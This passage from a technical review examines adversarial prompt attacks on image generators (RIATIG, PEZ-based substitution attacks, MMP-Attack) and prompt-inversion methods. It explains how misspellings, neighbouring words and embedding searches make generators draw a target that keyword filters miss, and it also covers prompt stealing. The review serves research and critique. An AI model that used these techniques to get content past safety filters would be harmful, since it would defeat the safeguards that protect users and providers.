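new pₘ = α · old pₘ + β / |best score now − best score before|

Here α and β are constants. If the best score hardly changes, the second term becomes large and more children mutate, which may help the search escape a dead end. If the score doesn't change at all, the formula divides by zero, so a working program needs a cap. Liu and colleagues took the rule from a paper on attacking speech recognition, *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018). That paper says the rule widens the search at the beginning and steadies it at the end. The formula could easily do the opposite, because progress usually slows near the end, which raises the mutation rate.

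### Choosing a word and changing it

Before mutating a sentence, the program decides which word to change. In a white-box attack it uses the gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding. In a black-box attack it deletes the word, generates another picture, and records the change in the score:

g(w) = S(G(p), y\*) − S(G(p without w), y\*)

Another softmax, over the absolute values of g, gives each word its chance of being chosen. In the black-box case, it again favors important words only slightly. Suppose that deleting one word of a ten-word sentence changes the score by 0.2 and deleting any other word changes nothing. The important word then has a 12% chance, and each of the others has just under 10%.

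This small preference requires generating many extra pictures. Testing every word in 50 ten-word children takes 500 pictures, plus 50 for the intact children and 50 more after mutation, or about 600 for one round. The published code lets the user turn off the word testing. Liu and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran, so the total number of pictures per attack is unknown.

The program can misspell the chosen word by inserting a space, swapping two letters, deleting a letter, or replacing letters with similar-looking characters, such as 1 for l and 0 for o. Swaps and deletions don't change the first or last letter. Liu and colleagues chose these changes because people usually still understand a word with a few wrong characters.

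The program can also replace the whole word with a neighbour from Word2vec, a model that gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. It discards neighbours that are a different part of speech, then uses a language model to discard those that don't fit the rest of the sentence.

Neighbours of the words in the start sentence would not help much, since the neighbours of "cows" are unlikely to include anything that leads to a boat. Liu and colleagues found that replacements unrelated to the target made the search too weak, so they use neighbours of the words in the target's caption, leaving out the closest ones. This gives the program a large hint, because it starts with a list of words related to boats and lakes and doesn't have to discover from pictures alone that some innocent phrase yields a boat.

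The clean-up also tries other prepositions in various positions and keeps the version that reads most naturally, assuming that prepositions have little effect on the picture. It then looks for milder misspellings. Some older generators have a fixed dictionary and replace every word outside it with the same "unknown" entry. For them "paking" and "parnikg" are the same input, so the attacker can use "paking", which looks more like "parking". The two aren't interchangeable for DALL-E 2, because CLIP's tokeniser would split them into different fragments.

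### A clock on a tower

One published prompt, "a cassavas that is on the side of a towe r", produced a picture of a clock on a tower. The target's caption was "a clock that is on the side of a tower", so the prompt differs only in replacing "clock" with "cassavas" and adding a space to "tower".

Cassava is a tropical root vegetable, unrelated to clocks. The rest of the sentence probably produces the clock. Captions that mention the side of a tower often go with photographs of clocks, so a generator may well draw one there even if "cassavas" has no effect on the image. One could test this by replacing "cassavas" with other unrelated words. If "a turnip that is on the side of a towe r" also gave a clock, the choice of "cassavas" would not matter, and the search would only have shown that the generator can fill in a missing word from context. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

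For a target with the meaning "a clock is flying in the blue sky", the search started from "a red double decker bus parking in let". The published prompt that seems to belong to this target is "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe", which no longer mentions the bus. It differs from the caption in only two words, and one of them, "colck", is "clock" with two letters swapped, which most readers would correct without noticing.

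Other examples also fail to show a generator drawing something the text doesn't describe. "A tran is passing through a villa ge" is a misspelt description of a train in a village. If the generator draws a train, it has read the prompt correctly despite the errors, as most users would want. In "A tr ee standing next to Baruntse", Baruntse is a mountain in Nepal. A zeedonk is a cross between a zebra and a donkey, so "Zeedonk is on the side of a hill" more or less describes a striped animal. Even "Napatree", which Zhang, Wang and Liu list among fabricated words, comes from Napatree Point, a beach in Rhode Island. These prompts may still get past a program that looks for particular words.

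The misspellings are supposed to preserve the meaning for a human reader, so when they are applied to the words of the target's caption, the more readable they are, the worse they hide the target. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to guess the target from the prompt, and only 20% of their prompts passed a check by the writing assistant Grammarly.

### Ranking the right caption among a hundred

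Liu and colleagues count successes with R-precision, which *AttnGAN* (2017) introduced as a test for image generators. A model that compares pictures with texts ranks 100 captions by how well they match the generated picture. One is the true caption, and the other 99 are chosen at random from other pictures. The picture passes if the true caption ranks first. For an attack, the true caption is the target's, so the clock prompt succeeds if the clock caption ranks above the other 99.

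Liu and colleagues report this as R-1 and add R-3, which only requires the true caption to be in the top three. R-3 isn't strictly R-precision, because R was originally defined as the number of correct captions, which is always one here. A score for the top three is normally called recall at 3. A random picture would pass R-1 about 1% of the time and R-3 about 3% of the time.

The choice of model for judging the pictures matters a good deal. In *TISE*, Dinh, Nguyen and Hua (2021) found that some generators scored higher on R-precision than real photographs, although their pictures were plainly not realistic. One reason was that researchers had used the same encoders to train and grade the generators. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by searching with CLIP and judging with another model, ViLT. Their success rates are therefore more convincing than those of CharGrad, which uses the same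 score for its search and its main measure of success.

The test is still lenient. *Realistic Image Generation using Region-phrase Attention* (2019) reports that R-precision falls as the number of wrong captions rises. Few of 99 random captions will be about clocks, and perhaps none about clocks on towers, so almost any recognisable clock tower would pass. R-1 shows that the attack has produced the right kind of scene, but not that the result resembles the particular photograph the attacker chose, even though the search uses that photograph to score every prompt.

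### Results on six generators

Liu and colleagues made ten prompts for each generator, using target pictures and starting sentences from COCO. The similarity in this table is the cosine similarity between the prompt and the target's caption, measured with a separate text model, the Universal Sentence Encoder.

| Generator | R-1 (out of 10) | R-3 (out of 10) | Similarity to the target's caption | Perplexity (rounded) |
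|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 8 | 9 | 0.24 | 523 |
| DM-GAN | 8 | 10 | 0.27 | 420 |
| DF-GAN | 9 | 10 | 0.34 | 559 |
| DALL-E mini | 9 | 10 | 0.27 | 420 |
| DALL-E 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.27 | 872 |
| Imagen | 10 | 10 | 0.23 | 704 |

Only two of the six models use diffusion. AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which one network is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. Liu and colleagues ran white-box attacks on these three. DALL-E mini stands in for the first DALL-E, which Dinh and colleagues describe as a transformer that builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

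For the two diffusion models, the attackers mostly worked on copies. Google had not released Imagen, so they used an open reimplementation. OpenAI gave each DALL-E 2 account only 15 free credits, far too few for a search that begins with 300 pictures. The attackers therefore made their prompts on an open version from LAION, a group that publishes large collections of captioned pictures, and then tried them on OpenAI's service. Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for the open version and the service. If the 10 out of 10 refers to the service, prompts made on the copy also worked very well on the original.

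The lower R-1 scores on the GANs may be due to the generators. Liu and colleagues point out that even ordinary captions pass only 85.47% of the time on one of these models and 88.56% on another, though they swap the two models. *DM-GAN* (2019) reports an improvement of 3.09 percentage points over AttnGAN's 85.47%. Their argument holds either way, because an unrecognizable picture won't match its caption, whether the prompt is ordinary or adversarial. Those percentages come from a different judge, so they can't be compared directly with the attack's scores.

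Liu and colleagues also sent the same prompts to DALL-E mini, DALL-E 2 and Imagen ten times each, and the target's caption was in the top three every time. The successes therefore don't seem to depend on a lucky seed, which is a concern because the search may have used only one picture per prompt.

### How natural the prompts are

Perplexity is the measure of naturalness in the last column. It uses a language model, here OpenAI's GPT-2, to calculate how predictable a text is. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

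perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log q(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where q is the probability that GPT-2 gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 420 means that GPT-2 was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 420 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Liu and colleagues conclude from these values that their prompts are fluent compared with normal text, but they give no perplexity for normal text, such as the COCO captions they started from. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a reader would find suspicious, for the same reason that edit distance is. A rare place name can make a good sentence unpredictable, while "Towe r" may raise the average perplexity of a long prompt only slightly even though a reader would notice it at once.

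At least one of the values appears to be a mistake. DM-GAN and DALL-E mini have the same perplexity, 420.16, and the same similarity, 0.27, which is unlikely for two sets of ten prompts for different generators. Another table gives the same perplexity for DALL-E mini, so the DM-GAN row is probably the wrong one.

The similarity column is more misleading, because Liu and colleagues label it "semantic distance". In their search formula, distance is 1 minus the cosine, and the attacker wants it to be high. In the tables, however, they mark low values as better and explain that a low value means little relation between prompt and target. That only makes sense if the column contains the cosine itself. A reader who took the heading literally would mistake the stealthiest prompts for the most obvious ones.

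Even with the right label, a low cosine similarity is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems. A text model may not recognise "colck" as "clock", so the misspelling can lower the similarity even when a person can still tell what the prompt is about.

### Older attacks on the same models

Liu and colleagues ran five other attacks on the three large generators: Daras and Dimakis's gibberish, Millière's macaronic prompts, Millière's evocative prompts, Struppek and colleagues' method of replacing letters with look-alikes, and TextFooler. TextFooler is an attack on text classifiers, which Liu and colleagues adapted by giving it their own picture score. The table gives R-1 out of ten; R-3 was the same for all five.

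| Attack | DALL-E mini | DALL-E 2 | Imagen | Similarity to the target's caption | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIATIG | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.23–0.27 | 420–872 |
| Macaronic prompts | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.39–0.46 | 4,931–6,815 |
| Evocative prompts | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.14–0.17 | 5,608–6,139 |
| Gibberish from pictures | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.16–0.18 | 5,074–5,285 |
| Look-alike characters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06–0.09 | 982–1,116 |
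| TextFooler | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16–0.18 | 1,848–2,625 |

The two zeros at the bottom mean little, because Struppek and colleagues did not design their method to produce a chosen object, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe both attacks as untargeted and hard to adapt.

Macaronic prompting is RIATIG's closest rival, succeeding 9 times out of 10 on DALL-E 2 against RIATIG's 10. RIATIG's advantage there is almost entirely in how the prompt looks. Liu and colleagues add that macaronic words stay close in meaning to their targets, giving the example "creepooky", made from "creepy" and "spooky". That example is easy to criticise because both words are English, and the meaning of "Uccoisegeljaros" is much less obvious. It also isn't clear how they applied Millière's manual methods to their own targets, or how much effort they put into each word.

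None of the older attacks succeeded on the three GANs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the GANs' small, English-only training data, which fits Millière's view that his made-up words depend on training captions in several languages.

### Random typos and fifty more attacks

To find out how much the careful choice of words contributes, Liu and colleagues replaced it with random insertions, swaps and deletions. R-1 fell from 9 out of 10 to 0 on DALL-E mini and from 9 to 1 on DF-GAN, but only from 8 to 7 on DM-GAN. It is hard to see how random typos in an unrelated sentence could produce the right scene seven times out of ten, and Liu and colleagues don't explain it.

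The prompts from random typos were also less similar to the target's caption, at 0.12 to 0.17 compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the full method. This fits the published examples, which suggest that the full method succeeds partly by adding words related to the target, bringing the prompt closer to the caption. But the test removes both the choice of important words and their replacement by neighbours, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The neighbours probably matter more, because a black-box attack only slightly favours important words.

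The attack's success rate depended on the source of the neighbours. With Word2vec, the attack passed R-1 nine times out of ten on DALL-E mini. With GloVe, another set of word embeddings, it passed seven times, and with WordNet, a database of word meanings, four times. Liu and colleagues suspect that Word2vec did best because of its larger vocabulary. Its looser standard for neighbours may also help, since a word that appears in similar contexts can point to the target without being a synonym.

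They also repeated the attack with ten different photographs for each target meaning. The average R-1 was 9.2 out of 10 on DF-GAN and 9.7 on DALL-E mini, with little variation. The choice of photograph therefore hardly matters, which is another sign that the attack targets a description more than a particular picture.

The largest test consists of 50 more attacks on each of these two generators, each with a different start sentence and target. On DALL-E mini, 45 of the 50 passed R-1 and 47 passed R-3. On DF-GAN, 42 passed R-1 and 46 passed R-3. The success rates stayed high, and this is much better evidence than ten prompts. But the prompts were less natural, with average perplexity rising from 420 to 641 on DALL-E mini and from 559 to 838 on DF-GAN. Neither generator is a diffusion model, and the attack did badly when Zhang, Wang and Liu later tried it on Stable Diffusion 2.1 under stricter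 rules.

Newer genetic searches use a language model to rewrite prompts instead of a list of typos and neighbours. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a search for prompts that expose biases in image generators. A language model writes the first prompts and proposes variations, such as "a nurse" for "a doctor". The program adds new prompts in each round to keep the population varied. It also keeps the best prompts from earlier rounds, whereas RIATIG's published algorithm replaces all parents with their children. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) use a model that handles both pictures and text to guide a similar search towards a given picture. Like a black-box attacker, they need only the generator's pictures, but they have no stealth constraint because they want a prompt that describes the picture in plain language.

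## Recovering a prompt from a given picture

Prompt inversion searches for a prompt that makes a generator reproduce a given picture. It has the same goal as a targeted attack but no stealth constraint, so the prompt may name everything in the picture. This makes inversion a good test of how precisely words alone can specify a picture. If a search that can use any words can't reproduce a particular photograph, an attacker who has to avoid the obvious words is unlikely to do better.

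### PEZ and the nearest real token

Most gradient methods for inversion build on PEZ, an algorithm by Wen, Jain and colleagues. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), which presents it, distinguishes hard prompts, which consist of real tokens, from soft prompts, which are embeddings that can take any values. Soft prompts are easier to optimise, but users can't type them as text.

PEZ doesn't generate any pictures during the search. Instead, it uses CLIP to look for a prompt whose embedding is close to that of the target picture x:

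minimise L(P) = 1 − S(f(P), g(x))

Here P is a list of M token embeddings, f is the text encoder, g is the picture encoder and S is the cosine. The attack is grey-box, since it needs CLIP but not the diffusion network. The loop runs as follows:

1. Pick M real tokens at random and copy their embeddings into P.
2. Replace each embedding in P with that of the nearest real token. Call the result P′.
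3. Calculate the loss for P′ and its gradient with respect to P′.
4. Apply this gradient to P instead of P′, so that P becomes P − γ∇L(P′), where γ is the step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the real tokens nearest to P.

Optimising P freely and rounding it to real tokens at the end is simpler but may give a bad prompt, because the optimum usually lies between tokens and the optimiser never calculated the loss for any real token. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work on language models in which this kind of rounding badly damaged well-trained soft prompts. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *EDITOR*, later measured the effect of rounding for an image generator and found a cosine similarity of only 0.167 between the optimised embedding and its rounded version.

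Another option is to round after every step and throw away the unrounded values. If two tokens are 10 units apart and each step covers 1 unit, rounding returns the search to the first token every time, so it never reaches the second. PEZ keeps the unrounded values in P, so its steps add up. The gradient stays the same as long as P′ does. After the sixth step, the second token is nearer, so P′ changes. Gradient attacks with a stealth constraint use this kind of projection too.

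In practice, PEZ did only slightly better than rounding at every step. Wen and colleagues took 100 pictures from each of four collections, ran 3,000 steps for each picture, and gave the resulting eight-token prompts to Stable Diffusion 2. A larger CLIP model, not used in the search, scored how similar the new pictures were to the targets. PEZ beat two methods that round at every step by 0.003 to 0.019.

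PEZ's average similarity was 0.674 on photographs from COCO and 0.711 on AI-generated pictures from the website Lexica. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that adds phrases from a large bank of keywords to an automatic caption, scored 0.690 and 0.762 with up to 77 tokens. When Wen and colleagues limited it to eight tokens, its scores fell to 0.575 and 0.532, so PEZ works well with few tokens.

The prompts mix real words, gibberish and the occasional emoji. For a picture of a campfire under the stars, the prompt included "campfire" and "milkyway". Prompts of about 16 tokens worked best. Longer ones came closer to the target in CLIP's embedding space, but the pictures didn't improve. This is probably because the search improves only CLIP's single embedding of the text, while Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder's full output.

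### Searching with the diffusion network

Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting*, replaced CLIP's picture encoder with the diffusion network itself. Their method, PH2P, adds noise to the latent of the target picture and looks for the prompt p that helps the network predict this noise best:

minimise, over p, the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, f(p))‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and x_t is the latent at timestep t, with more noise at higher t. Like PEZ, PH2P keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, but it is a white-box method because it needs gradients through the diffusion network.

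Mahajan and colleagues also checked how much the prompt matters at each noise level. For a picture made from the prompt "A cabin on a snowy mountain in the style of Disney", they compared the network's error under this prompt with its error under "Two dogs playing". The errors were almost the same up to about timestep 400. At these timesteps there is little noise, and the network can infer the remaining detail from the latent, so the prompt hardly matters. The right prompt helps only when noise hides most of the picture, so PH2P uses only timesteps from 500 upwards.

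On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PH2P's pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.77 to their COCO targets, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. Using all timesteps reduced PH2P's score to 0.72, and replacing its optimiser, L-BFGS, with the more common Adam reduced it to 0.65. Its prompts are easier to interpret than PEZ's but still aren't sentences, such as "toby enjoying rough navigate surfing surf wave implications".

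PH2P's advantage depends on the generator. *Visually Guided Decoding* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared PH2P with PEZ on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where PH2P scored 0.589 on COCO and PEZ scored 0.687. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tested PH2P on two newer generators, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. PH2P scored 0.410 and 0.427 on COCO, while captions from an ordinary captioning model scored 0.703 and 0.727. PH2P may fit its prompts so closely to one diffusion network that they work poorly on another.

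### Prompts that people can read

Kim and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain why these methods produce gibberish. The search looks for the text T that makes the picture I most probable, and

P(I | T) = P(I) · P(T | I) / P(T)

P(I) is the same for every text. They argue that dividing by P(T) favours improbable text, which tends to be awkward or uninterpretable. This is slightly overstated, because gibberish is also an improbable caption, so P(T | I) is small too. But nothing in the formula favours readable text, and very few possible token sequences are readable.

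Their own method, Visually Guided Decoding (VGD), adds such a reward:

maximise P_CLIP(I | T) · P_LLM(T)^α

The first factor, from CLIP, measures how well the text fits the picture. The second, from a language model, measures how natural the text is, and α sets its weight. VGD starts with the token that matches the picture best according to CLIP. The language model then proposes the ten most likely next tokens for each of the ten best texts so far, and VGD keeps the ten best of the 100 results. It stops at a length limit or when the score stops rising.

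VGD needs no gradients or access to the diffusion network, but it needs a version of CLIP that matches the generator's text encoder. Kim and colleagues got worse results with a version that didn't match.

The VGD paper claims the highest picture similarity on all four of its collections, but its table contradicts this. On Celeb-A, a collection of celebrity portraits, PEZ reached 0.622 and the best version of VGD 0.546. The versions that led on the other three collections used LLaVA-1.5, a language model that takes pictures as well as text. Without it, VGD trailed PEZ on all four collections at 32 tokens, for example by 0.670 to 0.685 on COCO, so the main benefit of plain VGD is readability.

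EDITOR, by Li and colleagues, also aims for readable prompts but uses gradients. It works in three stages:

1. A captioning model describes the target picture, and the text encoder turns this caption into embeddings.
2. The program generates a picture from these embeddings, compares it with the target pixel by pixel, and uses the gradient to adjust the embeddings. The starting noise stays fixed.
3. A separate model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, turns the result back into text. A correction model then revises the text several times to bring its embedding closer to the optimised one.

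PEZ adjusts embeddings before they enter the text encoder, whereas EDITOR adjusts the encoder's output. This output can't be matched to single tokens in a vocabulary, so EDITOR needs the third stage to convert it back to text. The cosine similarity between the optimised embedding and that of the final text was 0.737, compared with 0.167 from rounding, so the conversion still loses some of what the optimiser found.

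Li and colleagues tested several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 pictures from each collection. DiffusionDB contains real users' prompts and the resulting pictures. PRISM is a black-box method in which a language model repeatedly revises its prompts.

| Method | Access needed | COCO | LAION | Flickr | DiffusionDB | Perplexity on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | CLIP | 0.745 | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 8,838 |
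| PH2P | Whole generator | 0.789 | 0.826 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 11,079 |
| VGD | CLIP | 0.725 | 0.769 | 0.715 | 0.780 | 665 |
| PRISM | Generated pictures | 0.759 | 0.817 | 0.750 | 0.822 | 222 |
| EDITOR | Whole generator | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.807 | 81 |

EDITOR only ties with PH2P on LAION and does worse than PRISM on DiffusionDB. Its prompts for COCO are by far the most natural, but its results depend a good deal on the caption it starts from. When Li and colleagues started it from random text instead, its similarity on a set of Flickr pictures dropped from 0.784 to 0.658.

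Scores from different papers can't be ranked together because the papers use different generators, prompt lengths and versions of CLIP for scoring. PEZ's score on COCO ranges from 0.674 to 0.745 across papers, which is wider than most of the differences between methods.

### Description by a vision-language model

PromptEvolver, the black-box genetic search by Buchnick and colleagues, uses a vision-language model to write prompts. The model first writes ten different descriptions of the target picture, each about 50 words long. In each of five rounds, the program chooses pairs of prompts, favouring those with higher scores, and the model merges each pair. It keeps the details on which both prompts agree and checks the others against the target. About one in ten of the new prompts then gets a few further corrections. The program generates three pictures from each new prompt and scores the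 prompt by their average similarity to the target. It then keeps the ten best prompts, old or new.

The search tries about 60 prompts and generates up to 180 pictures. To test whether evolution helps, Buchnick and colleagues also had the same model write 60 descriptions at once and kept the best. They used the generator FLUX.2-klein-4B and 100 pictures from each of five collections. With evolution, CLIP similarity rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on COCO and from 0.79 to 0.84 on LAION.

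Part of this gain comes from the choice of measure. The program had selected the prompts with the higher CLIP scores by CLIP similarity, though with a different version of CLIP. On DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgements, these prompts did slightly worse than the plain descriptions on all five collections. When the search used DreamSim instead, its prompts beat the plain descriptions on that measure, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. Buchnick and colleagues also asked 94 people which reconstruction was closer to the original. The evolved prompts won 521 of 956 comparisons, or about 54%, which is unlikely to be chance but is a small improvement.

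A good plain description now seems to work better than most of the elaborate search methods. On COCO, the plain descriptions had a CLIP similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.73 for both PEZ and VGD. They didn't score highest on every collection, and the comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, which were developed for other generators. But Mallick and colleagues found much the same on FLUX.1 dev, where a vision-language model's description scored 0.754 on COCO and VGD scored 0.674.

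Mallick and colleagues' own method, PROVE, doesn't use the generator at all. An object detector finds the things in the picture, and a vision-language model describes each one. The program then checks every claim against the part of the picture it refers to. A claim c about region x with label l, such as "dog", stays in the prompt if

S(x, c) ≥ S(x, l) − δ

where S is CLIP similarity and δ is a small allowance, because CLIP tends to give longer and more specific texts lower scores. Counts and positions skip this check and come straight from the detector, since CLIP is bad at both. Mallick and colleagues report that PROVE outperforms the older methods on COCO, Flickr30K and Lexica.

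### What the words leave open

Even a good description fits many pictures. In one of Buchnick and colleagues' examples, the original picture shows a dog swimming in a dark green pool near a waterfall. The plain description produced a dog by a waterfall, but the dog faced the other way and the water was nearly black. Faces are even harder to describe, because a description of someone's age, hair and expression fits many people. PromptEvolver's CLIP similarity was 0.69 on celebrity portraits and at least 0.82 on the other four collections, although its DreamSim scores showed hardly any such gap.

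*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for recovering the starting noise as well as the prompt. For the prompt, a vision-language model describes the picture's content, CLIP picks matching style terms from a list, and a language model combines them into several candidates. The program keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP similarity to the target picture.

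The program finds the noise using DDIM, a form of the denoising procedure that adds no fresh randomness, so the program can run it backwards from the target's latent to noise without a prompt. This step requires the diffusion network. The two stages together take about 19 seconds per picture, compared with three minutes for PEZ and nearly ten hours for PH2P.

They then tested what each half contributes. SSIM compares patterns of brightness and contrast at the same places in two pictures, and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures using features that an image-recognition network extracts, so lower is better.

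| Recovered | CLIP similarity | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.334 | 0.452 |
| Noise only | 0.739 | 0.680 | 0.263 |
| Both | 0.928 | 0.643 | 0.371 |

With noise alone, CLIP similarity was 0.739, according to the table by Liu, Deng and colleagues. Their text describes a catastrophic drop to 0.263, but that is the LPIPS value. Noise alone reproduced the structure of the picture better than noise and prompt together. The prompt mainly improves the subject and style, while the noise determines where things appear.

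The program calculates the noise from the target picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the noise consists of 16,384 numbers, as many as the picture's latent, so having it is close to having a compressed copy of the picture. Nobody could find this noise by trying seeds, so a lucky seed can't make up for what the prompt leaves out, and a real photograph never had a seed. Comparing 0.928 with the scores of methods that recover only words is also misleading. With the prompt alone, Dual Inversion scored 0.807, and VGD scored 0.806 in the same paper's comparison on DiffusionDB.

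For ordinary seeds, Mahajan and colleagues report an average LPIPS distance on COCO of 0.462 between PH2P's pictures and their targets, and 0.435 between pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds. The generated pictures were therefore almost as far from each other as from the target, which suggests that the prompt had fixed most of what it could and the seed determined the rest. However, LPIPS compares pictures place by place, so two pictures of the same scene can be far apart just because the objects have moved. Without the distance between unrelated pictures, we can't tell whether these pairs are much closer than random ones.

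A rough calculation also suggests that a prompt can't fully specify a picture. Each token is one of 49,152 possibilities and so carries less than 16 bits, which means a prompt that fills all 77 of CLIP's positions can carry at most about 150 bytes. The generator has to fill in everything else from its training and the seed, so more precise wording can turn the dog round or change the colour of the water but can't specify every ripple.

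### Editing pictures and copying prompts

Most researchers present inversion as a tool for users who have a picture but don't know how to ask for it. If the recovered prompt is readable, users can edit the picture by changing a word. Li and colleagues removed the trees from a scene by deleting "trees", and got a fence by writing "fence" instead. Wen and colleagues combined two scenes, painted horses on a beach and a sunset in a forest, by joining their prompts. They also used PEZ to extract a shared style from several pictures and to shorten long prompts, sometimes to three or four tokens. Other proposed uses include tracing which model produced a picture.

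The same methods can copy prompts that people sell. Sellers on prompt marketplaces have to show buyers a sample picture, which may reveal much of the prompt. Mallick and colleagues describe PromptStealer, a 2024 attack that recovers the subject with a captioning model and the style terms with a separate detector. Buyers mostly want a certain kind of picture in a certain style, so the copy doesn't need to match the original wording or reproduce the sample picture exactly. Inversion recovers the kind of picture and its style much better than it recovers layout or fine detail.

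## Gradient searches that replace one subject with another

An inversion program may use any word that helps, so its prompt for a campfire can include "campfire". Zhang, Wang and Liu wanted prompts that produce a pizza without mentioning pizza. Their attack starts from an ordinary sentence about something else, such as "A cannon rests stoically on the historic battleground", and changes some of its words until Stable Diffusion draws the target. Replacing "on" with "pepperoni" in that sentence was enough to produce a pizza.

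They define the task formally. Given a target category t and a clean prompt x that has nothing to do with it, find a prompt x̃ for which

C(G(x̃)) = t
subject to Q(x̃, t) = 0 and Sim(x, x̃) ≥ ξ

G is the generator and C is the image classifier. Q is the keyword detector, which returns 1 if it finds a word related to the target. Sim measures how similar the new prompt is to the clean one, and ξ is the lowest similarity allowed. In practice, Zhang, Wang and Liu meet this similarity requirement by limiting which words the search may change or how many it may add.

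### Matching a sentence to ten pictures of a pizza

Optimising the first line of the definition directly would require gradients through the whole generator. The attack is grey-box and doesn't have them, so the search uses CLIP instead. Stable Diffusion first draws ten reference pictures from the prompt "a photo of pizza". CLIP's picture encoder turns them into embeddings r₁ to r₁₀, and the search looks for a prompt whose text embedding f(x̃) is close to all of them:

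minimise L_match = (1/10) Σᵤ [1 − cos(rᵤ, f(x̃))]

Using ten pictures probably helps because they have little in common except the pizza. A single picture might also pull the prompt towards a particular plate or table.

In effect, this is PEZ, including its way of rounding to real tokens, with ten target pictures and part of the prompt fixed.

Zhang, Wang and Liu allow two kinds of change. Word substitution keeps the nouns and replaces verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs. Suffix addition keeps the whole sentence and adds five words to the end.

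To hide the target, they also ban some words. They use Word2vec to find the ten words nearest to the target's name, split those words into tokens with CLIP's tokeniser, and bar the search from using those tokens or any non-English ones. With only ten words on the list, "pepperoni" was still available for pizza, "dracula" for vampire and "cessna" for warplane, and all three appear in the published prompts.

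Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, give a possible reason to target the embeddings of pictures rather than the embedding of a text such as "a photo of pizza". They filled each of 100 sentence templates with "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person". In the text embeddings, the four subjects were mixed together, and sentences from the same template could lie close to each other even when their subjects differed. The embeddings of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew from these sentences clustered by subject instead. A search that targets only a text may therefore partly optimize for its wording rather than its subject.

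Their own attack, MMP-Attack, combines the two targets:

maximise cos(f(x̃), r) + λ · cos(f(x̃), f("a photo of t"))

Here r is the embedding of one reference picture, and λ sets the weight of the text. Yang and colleagues report success rates above 81.8% on two open generators with only four added words. These rates are far higher than any that Zhang, Wang and Liu report, but the two papers use different prompts and different tests of success.

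### How often the target appears

Zhang, Wang and Liu had ChatGPT write 100 short sentences, each about a different object doing something somewhere. They paired every sentence with each of ten targets: rooster, toucan, mushroom, pizza, tractor, warplane, panda, peony, vampire and zombie. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew ten pictures for each of the 1,000 pairs.

Their main measure is acc-K, with K set to 5 or 10. The reported numbers make sense only if acc-10 counts a pair as a success when at least one of its ten pictures shows the target. They describe acc-K as the rate at which the first K pictures are classified as the target, which sounds like the share of pictures that succeed, but they report that share separately as acc-avg, and it is much lower.

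By this measure, word substitution succeeded for 44.8% of the pairs and suffix addition for 35.1%. The unchanged sentences scored 0.3%, so the targets almost never appeared by accident. The classifier is also a CLIP model, so both the search and the evaluation relied on CLIP.

Two earlier attacks did badly under the same restrictions. RIATIG reached 4.6% at best. ATM, an untargeted attack from Du, Li and colleagues' *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (2023), reached 4.8%, the same as the new method with a single added word.

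Zhang, Wang and Liu also varied the number of added words and the types of word that the search could replace:

| Change to the sentence | acc-10 |
|---|---|
| One word added | 0.048 |
| Two words added | 0.146 |
| Three words added | 0.244 |
| Four words added | 0.303 |
| Five words added | 0.351 |
| Prepositions replaced | 0.073 |
| Adjectives and adverbs replaced | 0.083 |
| Verbs replaced | 0.147 |
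| Prepositions, adjectives and adverbs replaced | 0.185 |
| Prepositions and verbs replaced | 0.276 |
| Verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced | 0.293 |
| All of these replaced | 0.448 |

The paper concludes from the lower half of the table that verbs are pivotal in a prompt, and that replacing them probably distorts the generator's attention. A simpler explanation is that the number of words the search can choose may matter more than their grammatical role. Many of the sentences have two-word verbs, such as "is docked", and the search replaced both words, in this case with "ghoul nun" to get a vampire. A typical sentence has fewer prepositions. Replacing the verbs also worked about as well as adding two words to the end (0.147 and 0.146). A test of this explanation would have to replace the same number of words of each type.

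### Changing the style and keeping the subject

In a style attack, the picture should still show the original subject, but as an animation, an oil painting, a sketch or a watercolour. The reference pictures are now in the target style and show various subjects, so matching a prompt to them would pull it away from its own subject.

To prevent this, Zhang, Wang and Liu first work out which dimensions of the embedding represent the subject. Take "A dalmatian is playfully chasing a ball in the park". They replace "dalmatian" with other things, such as "ladybug" and "white wolf", and compare the embedding of each new sentence xₗ with that of the original:

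mask = 1 where Σₗ sign(f(x) − f(xₗ)) > 9, and 0 elsewhere

An extra loss then penalises changes in the masked dimensions:

L_mse = (1/d) ‖mask ⊙ f(x) − mask ⊙ f(x̃)‖²

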